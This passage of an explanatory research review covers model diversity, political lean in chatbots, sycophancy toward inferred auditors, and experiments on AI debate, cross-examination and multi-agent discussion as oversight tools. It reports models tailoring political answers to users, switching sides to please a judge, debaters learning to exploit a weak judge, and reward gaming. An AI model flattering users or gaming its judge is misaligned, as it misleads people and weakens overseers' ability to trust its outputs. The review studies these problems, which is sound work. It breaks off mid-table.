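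The audit also found that a common way of choosing diverse teams mostly selects the least accurate ones. It uses a measure Kim calls strict diversity, which is the share of questions that two models don't both get right. Two models with 90% accuracy can score at most 20%, while two with 60% accuracy score at least 40%. Across teams, the measure's rank correlation with the average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99. Other measures followed accuracy less closely, but none consistently predicted successful voting on all three tests.

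*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing teams of equal ability. The researchers collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much a compression program could shrink two models' answers when it processed them together. Answers with similar structure shrink more. The researchers then removed the effects of answer length and character frequency. Pairs of models whose answers still measured as very different were somewhat less likely to share wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

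Five-model teams chosen for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority voting, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally able teams. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. The totals fall short of 100 because a team gave no answer unless at least three members agreed. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer wrong answers. These results are compatible with Kim's audit, because Tieman and Markou compared their teams with other teams, not with the best single model. Tieman and Markou think the effect is modest partly because today's models offer little diversity to choose from.

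### Which way models lean

Many political questions have no agreed correct answer, so researchers measure which way models lean instead of how often they err. These leanings have some importance under the theory in the previous section, because competition works best against biases that point in different directions.

Most models lean the same way. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang et al., 2026), 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control. The researchers grouped raters by their position on each issue, not by party, and didn't tell them which model had written an answer. The scores below run from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong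 approval).

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, instructed to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's answers were almost equally popular with liberals and conservatives. Conservatives liked them no better than GPT's, but liberals liked them less, which closed the gap. An average gap near zero can come from balanced answers or from slants that cancel out. Grok's answers did better with liberals on abortion and universal basic income, and better with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

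Part of the shared lean seems to come from the later stages of training. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave more than 40 models policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters and told each model to answer as a voter. Every model scored on the Democratic side of the scale. The researchers also compared three models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which includes preference training. On a scale where strong Democrats average about −3, two started near the centre and the third at −1.7, and all three ended at about −2.75.

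Those three models, Falcon, Llama and Qwen, come from developers in the United Arab Emirates, the United States and China. Although separate companies trained them with separate raters, they ended up with nearly the same political lean. Similar preference training could likewise correlate models' bets in prediction markets. The size of the lean depends on how it is measured, however. When Aldahoul and colleagues had the models vote on bills as members of Congress, most fell between the two parties.

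### Where Grok departs from the rest

Published findings about Grok seem to conflict. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that places Grok in the left-leaning majority and another that finds it the only right-leaning model of eight. Much of the conflict disappears when we distinguish being to the right of other models from being to the right of centre. Aldahoul and colleagues found Grok models the most conservative on average, but still on the Democratic side of the voter scale. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *POLITICSBENCH*, tested eight models in role-play conversations and found seven left of centre and Grok slightly right of it. However, Grok's answers varied so much that its average was not statistically distinguishable from the centre.

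A *Washington Post* test had similar results, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok 4.3 offered only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, compared with 80% for GPT-5.5 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always gave both sides. Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but it gave purely left-leaning answers more often. Arya, which Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Evidently, a developer's declared politics don't reliably predict what its model will write.

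Before the Swedish election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues gave six models 24,717 writing tasks each, covering 107 policy proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions. ChatGPT was more often neutral or ambivalent, and Grok 4.3 differed most, especially on migration, crime and gender. Grok's positions still had an average correlation of 0.627 with those of the other models. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, although none was significantly closer to one party than to another.

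Results for Grok also depend on when it was tested, because xAI changes it often. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, and only Grok's answers had noticeably changed as Washington's politics shifted. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, compared two releases of Grok in conversations about abortion. Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. A result for "Grok" without a version number may therefore describe a version that no longer exists.

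Different methods can also produce different results for the same version of a model. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that prompts made by filling in a template pushed both Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4 mini further from neutral than prompts written by a language model did. Results also depend on how researchers count refusals. In Timoneda's conversations, Grok 4.3 declined to take a position in 85% of its answers on abortion. Counting those refusals as moderate makes Grok look centrist, but the remaining 122 answers are clearly conservative. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), they averaged about 4 for strongly liberal users and almost 0 for strongly conservative ones.

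### Do audits measure the model or its guess about the user?

A deeper problem with these audits is that if a model adapts to the person asking, its score partly reflects what it infers about the researcher. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this using 30,990 responses from six models, not including Grok. They first gave the models three standard sets of political questions without saying who was asking. All six leaned left on all three.

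The researchers then repeated many of the questions, adding only one sentence in front, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The repeated questions included the 500 from Pew Research Center surveys on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most. For each of these, the researchers checked whether a model's answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

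| Who is asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats, across the six models |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican cue lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, enough to move every model to the Republican side. The Democratic cue raised it by only 10 to 17 points. On a measure that compares the full distribution of answers, the rightward shift was eight times the leftward shift.

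Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the asymmetry arises because the models already expect a left-leaning questioner. For the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. When no identity was stated, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, close to the 87% for a declared progressive. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses.

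Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim that the left lean is an illusion. In a smaller test, they introduced the questioner as an ordinary American answering a survey, as a student or as a retiree. The answers barely moved, so the lean is not just a response to academics. The sentence about being a conservative Republican may also work partly as an instruction to answer like one. A model whose answers are already mostly left-leaning also has more room to move right than left, which would produce some asymmetry whatever the cause.

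Forcing models to pick an option probably makes them look more easily swayed than they are in ordinary use. In Timoneda's study, scripted users revealed their politics gradually over several turns, and the models could decline to take sides. Across 7,500 conversations with six systems, the results varied widely by model and topic. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers and moved towards the user's view. Google's Gemma never took a position, and Claude took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else.

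On climate change and Nazism, by contrast, five of the six systems kept the same position for every user, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. All six readily adapted their answers to the user when asked about pineapple on pizza. Sycophancy therefore varies by topic and seems weakest on questions with a settled answer, where it would most damage accuracy.

Sycophancy also reduces independence in a way that benchmark scores don't capture. If a user identifies as a conservative Republican to two chatbots, both may shift their answers in the same direction. Their agreement then reflects the user's politics as much as any evidence, even if the models have nothing else in common.

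### Differences that could correct errors

The most promising way for models to differ is in the evidence they can access. If two models learned about the first section's vote chart from the same viral posts, a second opinion adds little. But if one of them can look up the certified count, it can correct the other, whatever their architectures or political leanings. Assigning several fact-checking roles to copies of one model adds no new evidence unless the roles involve different searches.

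A second model that adds no new evidence improves an estimate only if it is accurate enough and its errors differ enough from the first model's. Suppose one model's estimates of a vote total are typically off by 1 million and another's by 1.5 million, and neither is consistently too high or too low. A simple average of the two is more accurate than the better model alone only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.25. Giving the better model more weight can raise that limit to about 0.67. A weaker model whose errors differ from the better model's can therefore be worth including, but only if the person combining them knows roughly how weak it is.

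Opposite political leanings could also help by bringing out facts that one side would leave out. Grok and Claude may be a more useful pair on migration than Claude and Gemini because their positions are further apart. But these audits measure positions rather than accuracy, and a model can disagree with the others without correcting their errors. Testing whether it does correct them would require political questions with checkable answers and a record of which models miss the same ones.

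## Does debate between models help a judge reach the right answer?

A debate gives each model a reason to find the other's mistakes and point them out to a judge. In two experiments, people who judged AI debates became about 7 percentage points more accurate on contested claims about COVID-19 and about 16 points more accurate on little-known facts about technology. AI judges benefited less reliably, and some became less accurate. Both experiments with people used two copies of the same model, so they don't show what effect independent training has.

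### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method in which two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training reinforces whatever arguments win.

Suppose two models debate where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge favors it until the first model points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second model replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees most of the arguments for either place, but that doesn't matter if both models always make their best reply, because a model with a better argument would have used it.

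Debate can also break a large claim into pieces small enough to check. Suppose the claim is that Democrats gained 20 million votes, as the vote chart from the first section suggested, when the true figure is 8 million. The judge can't add up results from all 435 House districts but can look up one. The model defending the claim has to split the total between two halves of the country. The two figures must add up to 20 million, so at least one is wrong, and an opponent with the real counts can pick a wrong one. The model then splits that figure the same way. After at most nine splits, the dispute is about a single district, and the judge can compare the claim with the certified result. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

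Their general theorem comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge that can make only simple checks, q the question, and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the debaters' successive statements. With perfect play, the first debater wins if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

A debater wins if it can make an opening statement and then answer every possible reply until the judge accepts. With only one debater, the judge can settle just those questions whose answers come with evidence the judge can check directly (the class NP). With two debaters, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly.

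People are not perfect checkers, so the proposal depends on the claim, quoted in the first section, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A lie has to fit every surrounding fact, because a single fact that doesn't fit is enough to refute it. Irving and colleagues illustrate the claim with a photograph of a cat that the judge can't see. The honest debater says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar, arguing that the animal is a dog, says that the spot is a blade of grass. But then there should be more green just above or below it, so the liar has to invent a reason why there isn't.

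The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits and a program as the judge. Given six randomly chosen pixels of a digit, the program identified it 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns revealing six pixels in total, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name a false digit in advance. When the liar could instead win with any wrong digit, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. A debate therefore works better if each side has to commit to a definite claim rather than a vague one such as "the numbers look suspicious".

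In the original proposal, the models choose their own answers and may both choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign one model the right answer and the other a wrong one. This guarantees that one of them argues for the truth, which a debate between real chatbots wouldn't.

### When can an honest debater win?

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest model might in practice need far more effort to win than a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that honesty can win at a feasible cost if a person with enough time could check every step of the argument. In one version, a debater writes out the whole argument, the opponent points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. For an argument with T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly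 in proportion to T log T. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. (The protocol also lets the participants question separate copies of each debater, which can't coordinate their stories.)

Another version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves one out as badly designed. It must predict what share of human raters would agree with that decision, say 75%. If the opponent objects, raters examine that one study. The first model wins if close to 75% of them agree, and otherwise the opponent wins.

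The number of judgments in this version grows with the square of K, a measure of how far the final answer can move when individual judgments shift slightly. If K doesn't increase with the length of the argument, neither does the number of judgments. But when K is 1, the published formula still requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. Its constants suit a proof, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

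The guarantee doesn't cover arguments too long or complex for people to check even in principle. A dishonest debater might split a claim into many smaller ones so that only one is false and neither side can work out which. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say where the argument fails. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers try to reduce this problem by having the opponent estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true rather than find the false one.

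Partisan judges are a separate problem because these theorems define the right answer as whatever careful human judgment would conclude. If raters call every study that reflects badly on their party badly designed, a debater wins by predicting that verdict, and the debate reproduces the raters' bias. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people's judgments are wrong on some questions.

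### Early experiments: debaters who knew more than the judge

The first successful experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't freely read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let debaters quote from the text while the judge asked questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in consultancy to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. When Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024, human judges answered up to 88% of the questions correctly.

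Debate helped less when the debaters had no information the judge lacked. In that setting, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate didn't consistently beat letting an AI judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

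This fits the previous section's conclusion that a second model helps most when it has evidence the first one lacks. But most of these early judges had no reason to care which answer was right, while people come to political questions with an opinion.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who already had opinions. The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views from 650 candidates. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks.

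Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for an answer that was wrong about half the time. In both conditions, the judge then answered again. Each condition had 448 sessions.

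| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues instead emphasise that debate beat consultancy, by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the advantage among sceptics could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference between the groups arises because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. Based on the figures for each type of session, when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges ended up right only 29% of the time, compared with 47% for sceptics. People who trust scientific authority may also defer more readily to a model that cites papers, but the study didn't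 test this.

Judges' confidence followed a similar pattern. In Rahman and colleagues' study, confidence moved towards the truth after debate, by an average of 15.3 points for mainstream judges and 14.6 for sceptics. After consultancy, it moved away from the truth by an average of 12.6 points for mainstream judges and towards it by 6.9 for sceptics, though the change for sceptics wasn't clearly different from zero. The judges' final confidence had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, so confidence was only slightly informative after debate and was misleading after consultancy.

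The comparison with consultancy favors debate, because the consultant was wrong half the time and few people would keep using such an adviser. Judges in this study were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and in 37% when it was wrong. At those rates, a single adviser that was right about 70% of the time would do as well as the debates did. People might also trust an adviser more if they knew it was reliable. Adding an opponent assigned to argue the opposite could therefore lower accuracy on a question that one good chatbot usually gets right, but debate is more promising when nobody knows which model to trust.

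Debate corrected fewer of the judges who were confident in a wrong answer. Among judges who started out wrong, 33% of those with high confidence switched to the right answer, compared with 62% of those with low confidence. Consultancy corrected slightly more of the confident group, 42%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. For each topic, they first checked whether a person had a correct general belief or an incorrect one, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then asked about a related detail, such as whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic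 passenger flights in the 1970s.

Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated the detail in three short turns each, and each person judged one debate. Among the 92 people who were then asked about the same detail, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. Among 80 people who had a consultant instead, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The two groups differed less in final accuracy (57.6% and 48.8%) than in how much their accuracy changed, because the debate group happened to start about 10 points lower.

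The researchers also had AI models judge the debates. They gave each model a prior belief by instructing it to hold either the correct general belief or the incorrect one. The table compares people with one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Judge and method | Accuracy when the general belief was correct | Accuracy when it was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
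| People, consultancy | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% |

People with incorrect beliefs gained most from debate, though they were still wrong more often than right. Neither group's gain was statistically significant by itself. People's confidence rose from 58 to 68 after debate. It rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell slightly.

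Claude Sonnet 4 moved towards its assigned belief, whether right or wrong. The shift was larger when the researchers asked afterwards about a different detail of the same topic. On those questions, its accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with the correct belief and fell from 14.7% to 5.6% with the incorrect one. Debate would drive partisans further apart if they reacted like this, but the people in this experiment did not react this way.

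But the title's claim about weaker AI models is too broad. With the same kind of instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% overall, and from 3.5% to 20.2% even when told to hold the incorrect belief. The instructions are also a poor imitation of belief. The model was supposed to answer from an assigned perspective but change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results partly reflect how each model resolves that conflict.

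When AI judges were not assigned a belief, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other large commercial models showed little or no clear change, but all of them ended between 79% and 96%, far above the human judges. They probably knew many of the answers from their training, so they had less to learn from the debates. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with assigned backgrounds and beliefs benefited more from debate than from consultancy and reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people. Whether AI models make good judges seems to depend on the model, the question and the instructions.

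### Several judges instead of one

Irving and colleagues suggested that several judges might overcome an individual's bias. Carro and colleagues tested this by grouping people who had judged the same debate into panels of three and counting their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. When people talked in a group after a debate, their confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy didn't improve.

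Diversity mattered more for panels of AI judges. When seven-judge panels mixed models from different companies, discussion after the debate raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. In panels of copies, they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, while in mixed panels they gave up wrong answers more often. This is some evidence for using independently trained models as judges, but the researchers had also given the judges in the mixed panels different personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from mixing models.

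On a partisan question, a panel drawn from both parties might do better than one whose members share a bias, but these experiments didn't form panels by party.

### Can a debater win with rhetoric?

Competition gives a debater a reason to use whatever persuades the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four rhetorical devices in a preregistered experiment (they published their plan before collecting the data). Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story, and 369 people each judged one debate. In some versions, one side used more words, technical jargon or logical fallacies, or exploited anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received. The side using the device was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

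On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The separate estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that presentation can sway people who have heard both sides. It is weaker evidence against debate, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the side using the device and left the other side's speeches as they were. Debate is supposed to provide an opponent who points out fallacies, and these debaters never faced one. The researchers had also tested the debates on six AI judges and kept a rewritten version only if it moved at least one of them in the intended direction and none in the other, which probably selected unusually effective rhetoric. And since nobody in the study heard from a single adviser, it can't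 show whether debate makes people more or less vulnerable to such devices.

Some of the judges' answers suggest that a reply would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other reasons. Careful readers may be better at both tasks, so these figures don't prove that warnings or instructions would improve judgment.

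Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, and that side spoke first in the same two every time, so those two may just have been easier to solve. Other experiments avoid this problem by having both models write at the same time and then showing their arguments in both orders.

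Liu and colleagues told their models to use these devices. Models might also discover them through training, but the evidence so far is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training models to debate before a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 experiment, models trained with debate gamed their reward less than models trained in the ordinary way on an AI model's feedback.

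### Do models argue better for what they believe?

If models argue more persuasively for answers they would give anyway, accurate models should have an advantage when they defend the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested that premise with 145 moral dilemmas and other disputed questions. They first asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views several times and kept only the questions on which each model's answer stayed the same. The models then debated one another, and each argued both sides.

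All four models won more often when they defended the view they had already expressed. The researchers take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of which model was arguing for it. If the judge shared the debaters' views, arguments for those views would win more often even if they were no better. When a different model compared individual arguments without knowing which model had written them, it preferred the ones that went against the writer's own view. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether debate favours the truth.

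Even if models argue more persuasively for views they hold, this helps the judge only when those views are accurate. If both debaters share a misconception, as models from different companies often do, the one assigned the correct answer has to argue against its own view and may be less persuasive. Independent training would help to the extent that it gives at least one debater the right answer.

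Independent training also introduces a problem, because the two debaters may not be equally skilled. Although each model argued both sides, o3 won more than 70% of the time. A user who watched a single debate between o3 and a weaker model might learn more about their skill than about the question. Repeating the debate with the models' sides switched would help to show whether skill decided the result. If the same answer wins both times, the result probably reflects the arguments or the judge's own opinion, whereas if the same model wins both times, it reflects skill.

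Before some debates, the researchers described the judge as someone whose values conflicted with the model's own view and asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would be expected to favour. In a debate where both models choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues proposed, a partisan judge could therefore hear two models make the same case. Assigning the sides or hiding the judge's politics from the debaters prevents this.

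### What do the experiments show about partisan judges?

None of these experiments recruited Democrats and Republicans to judge claims that divide the parties. The COVID-19 study came closest, because its judges held opposing views on a subject that had become political. But before the debates, the sceptics judged 62% of the claims correctly and the mainstream judges 64%. Their general views had hardly affected their answers, which left little partisan error for debate to correct.

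In the technology study, by contrast, people's general beliefs strongly affected their answers. Those who held correct beliefs were 62% accurate, compared with 20% for those who didn't. Yet few people feel any loyalty to the idea that supersonic aircraft don't exist, and they can give it up without siding with political opponents or admitting that a favourite politician lied. The judges in the other study did have political commitments, but those commitments caused few errors.

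The samples are also too small to show whether debate helps one side more. The COVID-19 study estimated an odds ratio of 1.55 in favour of mainstream judges, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.74, which is consistent with no difference or a very large one. About a quarter of the judges' answers changed after a debate. At that rate, a study would need roughly 1,600 independent judgments from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in how much debate helped. The COVID-19 study had 216 debate sessions with sceptics and 232 with mainstream judges, and each judge took part in several, so the judgments were not all independent.

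Researchers avoid political questions partly because many lack settled answers, but some, such as questions about vote totals, have them. A better test would recruit members of both parties and give them checkable claims, half embarrassing to one party and half to the other. It would compare a debate between models with a single chatbot and with a plain link to the official figures. If the link corrected people just as well as the debate, the benefit would come from the evidence and not from the argument between models.

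Even such a test would have to pay people to read both sides, as the existing studies did. Outside a study, a partisan who dislikes the opposing model's first argument can stop reading.

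## Can models correct one another by questioning and discussion?

Questioning can expose an error when a model's answers contradict one another, but it often misses errors when the answers are consistent. Discussion makes models agree more often, but in most tests it barely improves their accuracy. Discussion helps most when one model has information that the others lack.

### How cross-examination works

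A witness who gives false testimony may contradict it under questioning. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *LM vs LM*. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, and another, the examiner, writes questions about it. After reading the answers, the examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns, then declares the claim correct or incorrect. It relies only on the examinee's answers and its own knowledge, without looking anything up.

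Suppose a model claims that Democrats gained 20 million votes between the 2022 and 2026 House elections. The examiner asks how many votes the party received in each, and the model answers 51 million and 59 million. Those totals differ by only 8 million, so the examiner rejects the claim.

Suppose the model learned its figures from the viral posts and gives the 2026 total as 71 million. When the examiner asks about turnout, the model answers that turnout broke all records. The model's answers are consistent with each other, so the examiner accepts the false claim.

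Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four collections. In one set-up, the model then behind ChatGPT examined each of its own claims three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

| Question collection | Claims that were true | False claims that the examiner rejected | Rejected claims that were really false |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 80.9% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
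| TriviaQA | 77.2% | 80.8% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| PopQA | 45.6% | 84.0% | 87.0% |

Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of its false claims. The rates in the table imply that about 82% of the PopQA claims that passed were true, compared with 46% of all PopQA claims.

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the last two columns, ranged from 79 to 85. When ChatGPT instead examined LLaMA, a small model from Meta, the scores ranged from 78 to 83. Using an examiner from another company was therefore no clear improvement, though the comparison is rough because the claims differed.

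Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of the success. When GPT-3 examined itself on Natural Questions, the F1 score was 78.0 with follow-ups and 68.3 without. But the 78.0 came from a majority verdict over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also ran only once, nearly all the gain came from repeating the examination.

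The researchers also read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one other false answer, as in the second invented exchange.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

Consistent errors remain a problem in newer models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked Qwen and Llama models of different sizes the same questions many times. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied between attempts, but no fewer of the errors that a model repeated every time.

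A detector that looks for varying answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the first kind of error but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Cross-examination might do better because it also includes questions about a claim's implications, but the study didn't test it.

Stable answers are still more likely to be right on average. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, found this across 16 models and six benchmarks by putting an irrelevant sentence before each question and measuring how much the answers changed. For example, they put a sentence about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. On short factual questions, this measure scored 0.82 on the same scale, compared with 0.79 for repeating the question unchanged and 0.49 for asking the models how confident they were.

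An outside examiner might catch errors that a model always repeats. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated an error every time, and found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. The earlier section on independence reported far more overlap, but its agreement rates covered only questions that both models got wrong. Here, the overlap may be low because the much larger Llama model answered many of the questions correctly.

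The second model's size also seemed to matter more than its origin when Tan and colleagues used its internal activity to detect a small Qwen model's repeated errors. The large Llama model scored 0.874 and a similarly large Qwen model scored 0.869. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) found that two small models of similar size checked each other's facts about as well as they checked their own.

### What happens when models read one another's answers

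In a multi-agent discussion, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. After a few rounds, the majority answer becomes the final one. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, although it has no judge and the models can change sides.

In the mathematical model of *Debate or Vote* (2025), the expected average accuracy of the participants stays the same from one round to the next. For example, suppose two of three models are right, so a vote would give the right answer. If each model copies the answer of a randomly chosen member (possibly itself), the expected number of right answers is still two. But after enough rounds all three will agree, and a third of the time it will be on the wrong answer. For discussion to do better than voting, right answers must be more persuasive than wrong ones.

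Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion between copies of the same model in *Who Convinced Whom?*. Three copies of a small model discussed questions for three rounds. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers without seeing the others'. The researchers repeated this with three different models. On questions with known answers, discussion was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers. But the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher than in the control condition.

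After twelve rounds on questions they had initially disagreed on, the three copies were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that had worked alone. Groups that began split two to one and ended unanimous usually settled on the initial majority's answer.

Models often switched answers before writing any reasons of their own. When the researchers forced a Qwen model to answer immediately after reading the others' messages, it already gave its new answer in 65% of the cases where it would go on to switch, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. So the reasons a model writes in a transcript may justify a change it has already made. The reasoning in the others' messages still influenced this model about twice as much as their bare answers did.

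*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that discussion among models can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. On one set of common-sense questions, discussion lowered accuracy in every group tested.

### Do models from different companies change one another's minds?

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, compared committees of similar and different models on 50 opinion questions, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Each model first chose an answer alone. At each turn of the discussion, it received either no instruction about tone, a friendly one (seek common ground) or a hostile one (test the other's position). It also reported its current answer privately. These are the results for discussions between two members:

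| Committee | Replies leaning towards disagreement under hostile instructions | Turns on which a model changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | 12.0% | 4.1% |
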